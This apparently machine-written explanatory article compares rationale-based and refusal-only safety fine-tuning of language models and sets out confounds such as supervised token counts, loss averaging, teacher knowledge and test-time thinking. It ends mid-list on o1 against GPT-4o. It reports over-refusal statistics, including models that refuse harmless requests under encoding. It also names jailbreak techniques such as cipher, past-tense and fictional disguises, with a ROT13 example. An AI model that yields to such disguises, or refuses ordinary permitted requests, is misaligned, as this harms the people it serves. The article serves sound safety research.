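# Matching data, tokens and compute when comparing rationale-based with refusal-only safety training

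## Refusal-only and rationale-based safety training

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Developers mostly do this by collecting harmful requests, writing or generating a reply to each, and training the model to produce those replies. In refusal-only training the reply is only a short refusal, while rationale-based training adds written reasoning about the request, either before the answer or as part of it. Several research groups report that rationale-based training protects a model better against disguised requests that its training didn't cover. But rationales are also longer than refusals, usually come from a stronger model, and teach the trained model to think before it answers. When comparing the two methods, it is therefore easy to attribute the effects of these differences to the reasons themselves.

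### One request, two training targets

One example request in *STAR-1* (2025), which describes a safety-training dataset of the same name, is "How to write a deceptive email to steal banking details?" The text that the model should learn to produce in response is the training target. A refusal-only target might be the single line "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." A rationale-based target for the same request might read:

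> The user wants an email that tricks people into giving up their bank details. Its only use is to take people's money without their consent, which is fraud, and the policy on personal data rules out helping with it. The request doesn't suggest a legitimate purpose, such as training staff to recognise scams. A general explanation of how such emails work could be acceptable, but a finished email would be ready to send. I'm sorry, I can't assist with that.

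Both training targets end in the same sentence. If the developer hides the reasoning from users, as Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) do in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, users cannot tell which kind of training the model had.

Rationales vary in form. Those in *STAR-1* are based on a written safety policy for the request's category, such as personal data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studies rationales in the visible answer. It splits the usual reply to a harmful request into a refusal statement and a rationale, and compares models trained on the statement alone, the rationale alone, and both.

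### How a target trains the model

A language model first goes through pre-training on very large amounts of text, which leaves it with broad knowledge but no settled habit of refusing. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces them one at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Training compares those probabilities with the target. If the prompt is x and the target consists of the tokens z₁ to zₙ, the loss on that example is

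loss = −[log p(z₁ | x) + log p(z₂ | x, z₁) + … + log p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)]

The loss is large when the model gives the target's tokens low probability. Each training step changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. The loss sums over the target's tokens, called the supervised tokens, and excludes the prompt's tokens.

The one-line refusal above has about ten supervised tokens and the rationale about a hundred. The refusal tokens also become predictable sooner. Once a model has learned to open with "I'm sorry", the rest of a stock refusal is nearly certain and adds almost nothing to the loss, so the model learns little from further examples beyond when to begin the phrase. A rationale changes with every request, so its tokens keep contributing to the loss for much longer. Wang and colleagues train their model to maximise the joint probability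 of the reasoning and the refusal, given the request.

Another model usually writes the reasoning used in this training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, calls the general technique distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". The stated aim in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) is to use a stronger reasoning model to give a weaker one reasoning abilities. The teacher commonly sees instructions that the student never gets. Wang and colleagues placed guidelines on how to reason before each harmful request, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the response, and deleted the guidelines before training. The student therefore learns to reason as the guidelines prescribe without having them in the prompt.

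A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The tokens in these steps are its test-time thinking, and generating them takes compute every time someone uses the model. A model trained on targets that begin with reasoning will begin its own replies with reasoning. The choice of target therefore affects both what the model learns and how much it writes before it answers.

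### Attack success, over-refusal and unseen attacks

People who want a harmful answer from a safety-trained model usually try more than the plain request. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023) describes a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a restricted prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. Its example of P is a question about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The modification may put the request in the past tense, set it in a story, or write it in a cipher. An unseen attack uses a modification that did not occur in the safety training data, and the research literature usually calls it an out-of-distribution attack.

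*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the fraction of attacks that a judge decides drew out undesirable behaviour. A lower rate indicates a safer model. The judge may be a person, a search for set phrases, or another language model. Wang and colleagues use Llama-Guard-3-8B, Meta's model for classifying content as safe or unsafe. They give it the original, undisguised request with the response to the disguised version, and report the percentage of responses it labels unsafe.

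An attack success rate is only as reliable as the judge and the procedure used to measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that studies use the same name for rates that measure different things. For instance, one study may score a single attempt per request, while another scores the most harmful of many attempts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that their automatic judge labelled 61 to 70 per cent of responses to harmless, undisguised prompts as successful jailbreaks, although these prompts contained no attack. They dropped the measure and counted refusals instead.

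Even with a perfect judge, a low attack success rate can mislead, because a model that refuses every prompt scores zero, as *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) notes. A comparison therefore also needs to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers often do this with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, as a question about how to kill a stuck process on a computer would. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a clinical trial, where a better survival rate doesn't make a new treatment superior until its side effects are known. Over-refusal is the most common side effect of safety training, and it can be severe. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on safety data without reasoning, and its refusal rate on XSTest rose from 6.0 to 59.6 per cent.

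Zhang and colleagues show that a score based only on harmful requests can hide indiscriminate refusal. They gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then with the letters replaced by lookalike characters, inside a template that described the text as encoded. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 per cent of the harmful requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Under the encoding, it refused 99 per cent of both. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, refused 91 per cent of the encoded harmful requests and 30 per cent of the encoded harmless ones. Judged by harmful requests alone, Llama looks slightly safer, although its refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful. The effect was smaller when bold mathematical letters replaced the lookalikes, with Llama refusing 59 per cent of the harmful requests and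 41 per cent of the harmless ones.

To show that one kind of safety training is better than another, a study needs to report both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate for each model, because a drop in attack success counts for much less if over-refusal has risen.

### The transfer claim

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) claims that training on reasons transfers better to unseen attacks than training on bare refusals. The company's o-series reasoning models learned to reason over the text of its safety rules, and the paper reports that this reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal. Wang and colleagues make the same claim about transfer for openly available models, on attacks such as ciphers and past-tense rewording. In contrast, *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training on direct refusals restored a reasoning model's safety more effectively than training on SafeChain,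 a dataset of safety reasoning, though it also reduced the model's reasoning accuracy more.

Proponents attribute the transfer to what the model must learn to predict each target. A stock refusal is the same whether the request concerns bombs or bank fraud, so the model can predict it from any surface feature that separates harmful from harmless training prompts. Wang and colleagues call such features superficial shortcuts. A cipher or a fictional frame removes the feature, and the model no longer refuses. A rationale is harder to predict by shortcut because its wording depends on who would be harmed, how, and which rule applies.

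The explanation also assumes that the model already has the knowledge it needs. Pre-training has exposed it to a great deal of text about fraud, weapons and the law, and on this view refusal-only training fails because it never prompts the model to use that knowledge. Wang and colleagues support the assumption with best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers to the same prompt and scores the best. A refusal-trained model whose first answer is unsafe often produces a safe one when sampled many times. The researchers conclude that the model has the ability but that refusal training does not reliably bring it out.

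They put the argument formally with an inequality from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how a system trained on one kind of data performs on another:

ε(test) ≤ ε(train) + d(train, test) + λ

Here ε(test) is the model's error on new attacks, in this case its attack success rate, and ε(train) is its error on the kind of request it was trained on. The term d is the distance between the two kinds of prompt in the model's internal representations, and λ is an error that no training of this model could remove. More refusal examples reduce ε(train), which is already close to zero for plainly worded requests, but they need not reduce d. If the model represents a disguised harmful request much as it represents a harmless one, d is large and the bound allows a high attack success rate. Wang and colleagues argue that training on reasoning brings disguised and plain harmful requests closer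 together inside the model. However, the inequality only sets an upper limit on the error, and it doesn't show that the reasons themselves reduce d. Any change to the training data that improved the representations would be equally consistent with it.

OpenAI's account puts more weight on time. It attributes failures in earlier models to their having to respond instantly and having to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples, without ever reading the rules themselves. In its example, a user sends a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The user asks how to take payments for a pornography site that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, the o1 model decodes the message, identifies the wish to hide from the police and checks this against the policy on helping people break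 the law. It then gives a one-line refusal. A model that must start its answer at once has to recognise the scrambled letters as a harmful request before writing anything.

### The rival explanation

A simpler explanation for the same results is that the rationale-trained model trained on more text, much of it written by a stronger model, and uses more computation on each prompt at inference. Any of these differences might have improved it, whatever the extra text was about.

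*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) presents a deliberately concise recipe that still uses 167 tokens per training example, about sixteen times the length of a ten-token refusal. In the paper's comparison, the *STAR-1* data are two to four times less efficient than this recipe, and the SafeChain data six to ten times less. A model trained with the concise recipe writes 69 tokens per query.

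Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the targets for both their models, and trained both on the same harmful requests for the same number of passes through the data. The model trained on rationales still received much more teaching from GPT-4o, a difference that is easy to overlook. A ten-token refusal is nearly the same whoever writes it, but several hundred tokens of analysis reflect many abilities that GPT-4o has and the smaller student lacks.

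*RAPO* (2026) cites earlier findings that more thinking tokens can make reasoning models more robust to attack. Wang and colleagues, who support rationale-based training, also write that supervision with reasoning encourages the model "to perform more computations" on each query, and use this to explain why it draws on its latent knowledge. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which component of rationale-based training produces the benefit, and they could both be right.

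A confound is a factor that changes together with the one under study and could produce the effect by itself. Here the factor under study is whether the target gives reasons, but the target's length, the amount of material from the teacher and the trained model's test-time thinking change with it. An experiment that varies all of these at once can show that the whole package works, which may be all that a developer choosing between two ready-made datasets wants to know. It cannot show that the reasons are responsible, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for careful rationales or use cheaper extra refusals instead.

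Response length can also confound comparisons outside safety research. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a few opening tokens raised the accuracy of the model Olmo-3-7B, but also lengthened its average response from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. To test whether length explained the gain, the researchers tried other openings, some of which made responses about twice as long as the helpful one did. Those openings scored worse than no opening at all. When the researchers cut the responses to equal lengths, the helpful opening still scored higher from 1,000 tokens upward, so length did not account for the gain.

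Rationale-based safety training may outperform refusal-only training because of the content of the reasons or because it supplies more training text. If content matters, short rationales should keep most of the advantage, and a refusal-trained model given the same amount of text should still do worse on unseen attacks. If quantity matters, the advantage should shrink as the rationales get shorter and mostly vanish once both methods use the same amount of text. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that short and templated reasoning protected models about as well as longer reasoning, which is early evidence that content matters. However, even a short rationale is many times the length of a refusal, so this finding counts against the need for long rationales but leaves the comparison with bare refusals open.

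## What changes when a rationale is added, and how to match it

Adding a rationale to a training target changes five things besides the reasoning itself: the number of examples, the number of supervised tokens, the optimizer steps and the gradient signal in each step, the knowledge the teacher supplies and the compute it uses to generate the rationale, and the number of tokens the trained model writes in use. These depend on one another, so equalising one usually unbalances another.

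In an invented example, a developer builds two training sets from the same 1,000 harmful prompts. Each target in the refusal-only set is a 20-token refusal. The rationale-based set puts 400 tokens of reasoning before the same refusal, so each target has 420 tokens.

### Examples and supervised tokens

The two sets are row-matched, with 1,000 examples each. The refusal-only set has 20,000 supervised tokens and the rationale-based set has 420,000, which is 21 times as many. Two formulas connect these counts to the training run:

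supervised tokens seen = N × E × n

optimizer steps = N × E ÷ B

Here N is the number of examples, E the number of passes through the data, n the number of tokens in each target, and B the batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update. With one pass and a batch size of 10, both models receive 100 updates. The comparison is then step-matched as well as row-matched, but the model trained on rationales still has 21 times as much text to learn from.

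To match tokens, the developer has to change N or E. The refusal-only set would need 21,000 refusals to reach 420,000 tokens, or the rationale-based set could shrink to 20,000 tokens, about 48 rationales. At a batch size of 10, the enlarged refusal run takes 2,100 steps, while the shrunken rationale run takes 5. Raising the batch size to 210 brings the refusal run back to 100 steps, but each step then averages over 210 examples instead of 10. As long as the targets differ in length, no choice of N, E and B can equalise examples, tokens, steps and batch size at once.

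The developer also needs prompts for the extra 20,000 refusals. If the developer collects new harmful prompts, the refusal-trained model trains on 21 times as many different requests, which could itself help against unseen attacks. If the developer instead repeats the original 1,000 prompts 21 times, the token count rises but the training data contains nothing new. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open language models, tested prompt reuse in preference tuning, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Expanding a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by reusing its prompts with new pairings of replies left average performance about the same, while adding unique prompts improved it.

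Cutting the rationale-based set from 1,000 prompts to 48 puts the rationale-based model at a disadvantage. It has far fewer prompts to learn from, and its training may leave out whole categories of harm.

Matching tokens also does not equalise compute, because the model processes the prompt as well as the target. If each prompt has 50 tokens, the model processes 470,000 tokens for the 1,000 rationale examples and 1.47 million for the 21,000 refusals. The refusal run then takes about three times as much compute, although both runs have the same number of supervised tokens.

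In real datasets too, reasoning data can make up a larger share of the tokens than of the examples. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a general training set with 3.5 million reasoning examples and 1.6 million others, and the reasoning examples are on average five times as long. They therefore make up 69 per cent of the examples and about 92 per cent of the tokens.

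### How the loss weights each token

The basic training loss sums over every supervised token. Trainers usually turn the sum into an average, and they can do so in two ways. Write ℓ(i,t) for the loss on token t of example i and nᵢ for the number of supervised tokens in that example. For a batch of B examples:

token-mean loss = (1 / Σᵢ nᵢ) × Σᵢ Σₜ ℓ(i,t)

example-mean loss = (1 / B) × Σᵢ [(1 / nᵢ) × Σₜ ℓ(i,t)]

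The token-mean loss weights every token equally, at 1/Σᵢnᵢ, so a long example counts for more than a short one. The example-mean loss weights every example equally, at 1/B, so each token of example i has weight 1/(B × nᵢ) and counts for less the longer the example is.

If the batch contains only harmful prompts, the two averages are equal, because all the targets in a set have the same length. In the refusal-only set, the 20 refusal tokens get all the weight in the loss. In the rationale-based set, they get 20/420 of it, or 4.8 per cent, and the reasoning tokens get the rest.

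The averages diverge when developers mix ordinary examples into safety training, as they often do to limit over-refusal. Suppose each harmful prompt shares its batch with one harmless prompt that has a 420-token answer. The weights are then as follows.

| Training set | Averaging | Share of the loss on the harmful example | Share on its 20 refusal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-only | Token-mean | 4.5% | 4.5% |
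| Refusal-only | Example-mean | 50% | 50% |
| Rationale-based | Token-mean | 50% | 2.4% |
| Rationale-based | Example-mean | 50% | 2.4% |

Under token-mean averaging, switching from refusals to rationales raises the harmful example's share of the loss from 4.5 to 50 per cent. The rationale-trained model might then do better only because safety's share of the loss is eleven times as large. Under example-mean averaging, the harmful example counts for half the loss in both sets, but the weight on the refusal tokens falls by a factor of 21. Because both methods change the weighting, a study needs to report which one it used and what else was in the batch.

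*Tulu 3* uses a third option and leaves the loss as a sum. Each refusal token then has the same weight in both sets, and the rationale adds its own gradient. Each update can become much larger, so the learning rate needs retuning.

Trainers can also change the weighting by accident. When a batch is too large for the computer's memory, the software splits it into mini-batches and may average the mini-batches' average losses. With one example in each mini-batch, the result is exactly the example-mean loss. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found this fault in widely used open training software. Correcting it when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions raised the average benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1. Correcting only a separate fault, which discarded part of the gradient, raised the score from 48.3 to 53.4.

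Several research groups compared their new methods with baselines weakened in this way. After Limozin and colleagues repaired the standard recipe, it beat all of those methods on mathematics benchmarks. Poorly chosen settings mattered as much as faults in the recipe. One group's baseline used a learning rate ten times lower and a batch size twice as large, and it scored 5.5 points below a tuned version of the same recipe. In a safety comparison, the refusal-only model is the baseline, and a learning rate chosen for 420-token targets may work badly for 20-token targets, so a fair comparison requires tuning each model separately.

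In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on replies it generates itself, the choice of average also affects how much the trained model writes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differ only in the averaging. One drifts towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones, and the paper warns that the common default favours longer replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, adds that the bias can be towards overthinking or against strategies that need more tokens.

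### Why repeated refusals stop teaching

Even with 420,000 supervised tokens on each side, the model would learn much less from the refusals, because a token it already predicts confidently produces almost no gradient. The gradient determines the direction and size of the change training makes to the weights to reduce the loss.

For each possible next token j, the model computes a score sⱼ, and it turns the scores into probabilities:

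p(j) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If the correct token is y, the loss on this token is

ℓ = −log p(y) = −s_y + log Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Differentiating with respect to the scores gives

∂ℓ/∂s_y = p(y) − 1

∂ℓ/∂sⱼ = p(j), for every other token j

The first line is minus the probability that the model has not yet given to the correct token. The entries for the wrong tokens add up to that same missing probability, 1 − p(y). The whole vector therefore has a length of at most √2 × (1 − p(y)). The chain rule carries the result from the scores to the weights θ. If C is an upper limit on how strongly the scores respond to a change in the weights, then

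‖∇ℓ(θ)‖ ≤ √2 × C × (1 − p(y))

As p(y) approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero. The upper bound on the gradient is 500 times smaller for a token that the model predicts with probability 0.999 than for one it predicts with probability 0.5.

In the invented example, suppose the model has been trained until it gives the first refusal token a probability of 0.99 and each of the other 19 a probability of 0.999. Summing 1 − p over the refusal's 20 tokens gives 0.01 + 0.019 = 0.029, so 21,000 refusals give about 610. Suppose also that the tokens in a rationale still have an average probability of 0.6. One rationale then gives 400 × 0.4 = 160, and 1,000 rationales give 160,000. With equal token counts, the rationales supply about 260 times the signal. Just 48 rationales would supply about 7,700, or about 13 times as much as all 21,000 refusals.

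These sums describe only one point in training. Early on, the model is also unsure of the refusal, and later the rationales become more predictable too. A large gradient is not necessarily useful, because part of what the model learns from the rationales will be the teacher's phrasing rather than anything about harm.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a model at the start of safety training in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that the model gives each token after the first few in a response a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. The gradient of the model's predictions at those later positions then stays below C√(2ε), so training mostly changes the tokens that begin the refusal. Their measurements support a weaker version of this assumption. Given 256 harmful instructions with matching refusals, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B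 became much more confident after the opening tokens, but their probabilities settled around 0.5 instead of near 1. Fine-tuning on one stock sentence should raise these probabilities because the wording doesn't vary.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also places the strongest gradients on the early tokens, but attributes them to position. An early token influences every later prediction, while a late token contributes only to its own term in the loss. If position is the main cause, the late tokens of a long rationale also contribute less to training than their number suggests, so the 21-fold difference in supervised tokens overstates the difference in training.

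Refusals also produce gradients that point in similar directions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which repairs the safety of fine-tuned models with a single training example, compares the gradient of one refusal with that of a whole batch of safety examples. The two were highly similar in every model tested, and the safety gradients lay in a few directions. If that holds during ordinary safety training, 20,000 refusals to new prompts would push the weights mostly in the same directions as the first few.

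Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by the size of recent gradients, so updates shrink more slowly than gradients do. A long run on refusals that the model has already learned can therefore keep moving the weights in response to the small errors that remain. This might make the model refuse more broadly without improving its recognition of harm, so a token-matched refusal run needs an over-refusal test at least as much as the rationale run does.

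### What the teacher knows and what its text costs

A long rationale passes on far more of the teacher's knowledge than a stock refusal does, even when the same teacher writes both. The teacher can also change along with the target, as it did in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. The paper's training sets were row-matched, with 1,000 harmful and 100 harmless examples in each. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long rationales, GPT-4o wrote the short and templated ones, and the targets without reasoning were one fixed sentence that needed no teacher. A difference between long and short rationales could therefore also be a difference between two teachers. The researchers checked this on one model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short rationales instead of GPT-4o, the average attack success rate doubled from 7.3 to 14.7 per cent. The ranking of the methods stayed broadly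 the same, but changing the teacher alone could move the result by more than some of the gaps between methods.

Generating good rationales can also require many failed attempts. The same researchers looked for flawed reasoning in the text DeepSeek-R1 wrote under its default instructions, such as places where it rejected the harmful request but hesitated over the persona wrapped around it. Removing every flawed example would have left 6.6 per cent of the data. At that rate, a developer who wants 1,000 clean rationales of 420 tokens has to generate about 15,000 drafts, or 6.4 million tokens, while the fixed refusals need no generation. The researchers avoided most of this extra generation by rewriting the instructions to the teacher, but that requires finding instructions that work.

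If the two methods were matched on tokens instead of rows, the refusal-only side could use its 6.4 million tokens to have the teacher write disguised versions of the harmful prompts, then train on refusals to all of them. That might narrow the gap on unseen attacks more than adding plain requests would. This comparison would be useful to a developer with a fixed budget, though it would explain little about why rationales work.

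### Tokens at test time

A model trained on 420-token targets will tend to write replies of about that length. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics problems in Bangla, measured this effect outside safety. A Qwen model trained on answers alone wrote 23.2 tokens per problem, and the same model trained on worked reasoning wrote 382.7, or 16.5 times as many. For a DeepSeek model, the increase was from 7.1 to 372.6 tokens, or 52.5 times as many. The longer replies were no more accurate for either model on problems like those in the training data, but they were 20 to 28 points more accurate on unfamiliar problems. This resembles the claim that safety rationales improve transfer, and it has the same confound, since reasoning and reply length changed together.

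In models that already reason at length, training on safety rationales can shorten the reasoning. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) measured how much Qwen3-8B wrote on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The original model averaged 7,554 tokens, compared with 3,449 after training on the STAR-1 data and 5,105 after training on SafeChain. The rationales were shorter than the model's usual reasoning, and training on them seems to have shortened its thinking even on questions unrelated to safety.

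Training a reasoning model on targets without reasoning can make it stop reasoning entirely. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry answers that had no separate thinking section. On chemistry questions, two of them, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped producing any valid reasoning, while their accuracy rose to between 50 and 57 per cent. The loss also spread to mathematics, where Qwen3-8B, under its default format, produced valid reasoning in only 60 per cent of responses and answered 80 per cent of problems correctly. When it did reason, it was right 98 per cent of the time.

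The size of the loss depended on small differences in formatting. Llama-R1-8B kept valid reasoning in 71 per cent of its chemistry responses when the training targets contained an empty thinking section, and in none when the targets left it out. Refusal-only targets for a reasoning model have to take one of these two forms. A refusal-trained reasoning model may therefore do worse on unseen attacks because it has stopped thinking, and the format of its targets could affect this as much as their content. A study can check for this by reporting how often each trained model produces any thinking and how long that thinking is.

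Researchers can equalise test-time tokens by cutting the thinking off at a fixed length or by telling the model how long to think. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used the second method. It added an instruction to each SafeChain prompt to think for n tokens, with n drawn at random between 0 and 4,000, and trained the model with a reward that combined a safety score and a length penalty. Researchers can also use best-of-N sampling as a control by giving the refusal-trained model more attempts, since 21 sampled refusals use as many tokens as one 420-token reply.

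### Designs that match one or more quantities

The table applies the main designs to the invented example. In every row, the last column lists differences that could still explain a gap between the two models.

| Design | What it equalises | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Row-matched: 1,000 refusals, 1,000 rationales | Prompts and examples; also steps, at equal batch size and passes | Supervised tokens (21 times as many), teacher's knowledge, test-time tokens |
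| Token-matched, more refusals: 21,000 against 1,000 | Supervised tokens | Number of prompts or repeats, steps or batch size, gradient signal, teacher's knowledge, test-time tokens |
| Token-matched, fewer rationales: 1,000 against 48 | Supervised tokens | Range of requests covered, steps or batch size, gradient signal, teacher's knowledge, test-time tokens |
| Step-matched | Optimizer updates | Tokens and gradient signal per update, teacher's knowledge, test-time tokens |
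| Length-matched filler: refusals padded to 420 tokens | Examples, supervised tokens, steps, and roughly the test-time tokens | How predictable the filler is, side effects of learning to write filler |
| Loss masked on the rationale | Examples, supervised tokens, steps | The rationale as context, gradient signal on the refusal, whether the model thinks at test time |
| One teacher for both sets | Who writes the targets | Amount of teacher text, supervised tokens, test-time tokens |
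| Equal test-time budgets | Tokens generated per query | Every difference in training, quality of thinking at a forced length |
| Two-by-two: rationale or none in training, thinking on or off at test | Thinking at test, within each comparison of training sets | Supervised tokens, gradient signal and teacher in training; unfamiliar formats at test |

Length-matched filler equalises more variables at once than any other single control, but its value depends on the text. A repeated boilerplate paragraph soon becomes as predictable as a stock refusal, so its gradient also shrinks to almost nothing. Varied but irrelevant text continues to produce a gradient, but it teaches the model to ramble before refusing. A stricter filler would be the rationale for a different harmful request, which would match the real rationale in length, vocabulary and author and differ only in its relevance to the prompt.

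*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tests filler directly, though outside safety. Wang and Reid gave six models ready-made reasoning for school mathematics problems and asked them to complete the answer. The reasoning was either concise (about 19 words), fuller (about 139 words), or the concise version padded to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text. Padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points compared with the concise version. The fuller reasoning beat the padded version on every model, by 2 to 25 points. Wang and Reid conclude that length-matched filler recovered none of the benefit of fuller reasoning, although one model, Mistral-7B, gained slightly from the filler.

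The study concerns general reasoning benchmarks, not safety, and it supplied the text at test time without training any model on it. On commonsense questions, the longest reasoning lowered accuracy for two of the four models, so the result may not carry over even to other kinds of reasoning. Wang and Reid also cite earlier work in which meaningless filler did help on algorithmic tasks after the models had trained to use it. In a safety experiment with filler in the training targets, the model could also learn to use it.

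The developer can instead mask the loss, leaving the rationale in the training text but computing the loss only on the 20 refusal tokens, so that both sets have 20,000 supervised tokens. The model then learns to refuse after reading reasons but never learns to write them. The reasons also make the refusal easier to predict, because a passage that ends by ruling out help almost always leads to a refusal, and this further shrinks the gradient on the refusal tokens. Some safety recipes already mask part of the text. *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, for example, masks the model's original reasoning.

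Masking also shows that token counts predict the effect of training poorly. Teknium and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model ran past its length limit on 60 per cent of coding problems. They cut its reasoning off at 30,000 tokens and trained it with the loss on only two tokens, the marker that closes the reasoning and the one that ends the text. They also mixed in some of the earlier training data. The overrun rate fell to 0.1 per cent, and no benchmark score dropped by more than 3.9 per cent of its earlier value.

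The two-by-two design is the only one in the table that separates the effect of training from the effect of thinking at inference time. In a second invented example, the refusal-trained model has an attack success rate of 40 per cent with thinking off and 30 per cent with thinking on, and the rationale-trained model has rates of 25 and 10 per cent. The usual comparison is between the refusal-trained model with thinking off and the rationale-trained model with thinking on, so the whole 30-point drop is attributed to rationales. If we change the training first and then turn thinking on, each accounts for 15 points. If we turn thinking on first, it accounts for 10 points and training for 20. The 5-point difference is an interaction, because thinking helps the model more once rationale training has taught it what to think about.

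Two of the four conditions in this design put a model in a situation it did not train for. A refusal-trained model that has to think may produce aimless text, and a rationale-trained model with its thinking switched off has to answer in an unfamiliar format. Either could raise the attack success rate for reasons unrelated to the value of reasoning. Visible thinking might also matter less than its length suggests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites findings that on easier problems, researchers can often read the final answer from the model's internal state at the first tokens, so later reasoning may partly justify an answer the model has already settled on. If refusals work the same way, switching thinking off would change little, and most of the advantage of rationale-based training would have to come from the training itself. The researcher would still need filler or a token-matched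 set to find out whether that advantage came from the reasons or from the extra text.

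## OpenAI's deliberative alignment and later controlled comparisons

Deliberative alignment is the best-known use of rationale-based safety training in commercial models. When OpenAI introduced it in December 2024, the company compared a finished reasoning model with finished models of other kinds, so almost every quantity discussed in the previous section differed. Two later OpenAI studies, from August 2025 and June 2026, used equal training budgets for the models they compared. Neither compares rationales with bare refusals, but the 2025 study shows how much of a gap between two released models can come from factors other than the safety method.

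### How deliberative alignment works

The procedure starts with an o-series-style reasoning model that OpenAI trains to be helpful, without any safety-relevant data. If a user asked this model for an email to steal banking details, it would probably reason about how to make the email convincing and then write it.

The same model then writes its own safety data. OpenAI starts with prompts labelled by type of harm, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. For each prompt, it puts the part of its written policy on that type of harm into the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message. The model reasons about the request, refers to the relevant rules and answers. A separate judge model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI drops the poor ones. Finally, OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt, so each training example consists of a plain request, reasoning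 that refers to the policy's rules, and an answer.

Supervised fine-tuning on these examples computes the loss on both the reasoning and the answer. To predict the reasoning, the model has to learn the rules and how to apply them. In the paper on the method, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) call this context distillation, because training moves information from the prompt into the model's weights.

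The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and answer to each safety prompt, the judge gives a score based on the policy, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Guan and colleagues describe this stage as high-compute. No human writes or labels a response at any point in the training.

Earlier methods also used written rules, but only to produce training labels. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against a list of principles, and training then uses those judgements but not the principles.

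In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model writes the rationales it later trains on, which avoids one of the confounds from the previous section, a stronger teacher. The extra knowledge comes from the policy text. Such text may help open models less, since they typically lack advanced reasoning abilities. Jin, Wu and colleagues found in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* that citing explicit rules improved these models' safety inconsistently and made them less helpful.

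Guan and colleagues also tested how much each stage contributes. They report that fine-tuning on the reasoning gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refines its safety reasoning. This comparison helps a developer decide whether to use both stages. It doesn't show what the rationales add, because the model reasons in both stages and neither uses bare refusals as targets.

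### o1 against GPT-4o

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It tested jailbreak resistance with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that combines forbidden requests with known jailbreaks, and over-refusal with XSTest. o1 gave fewer harmful answers than the other models and refused fewer harmless prompts. Two months later, OpenAI (2025) published figures for three of its models in the system card for the newer GPT-4.5. Higher is better in every row.

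| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safety against the most effective tenth of attacks | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks collected from human testers | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Difficult harmful requests, safe responses | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI's standard set, harmless prompts answered | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

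The 50-point gap on StrongREJECT is so large partly because, for each forbidden request, the benchmark counts only the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best against the model. A model that resists most attacks but has a few serious weaknesses therefore scores badly. On the jailbreaks from human testers, GPT-4o already scored 0.97, which left o1 almost no room to improve. The last two rows show that o1 answered more harmless prompts than GPT-4o did, which suggests that it did not gain its robustness by refusing everything.

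Several differences between o1 and GPT-4o could explain these results:

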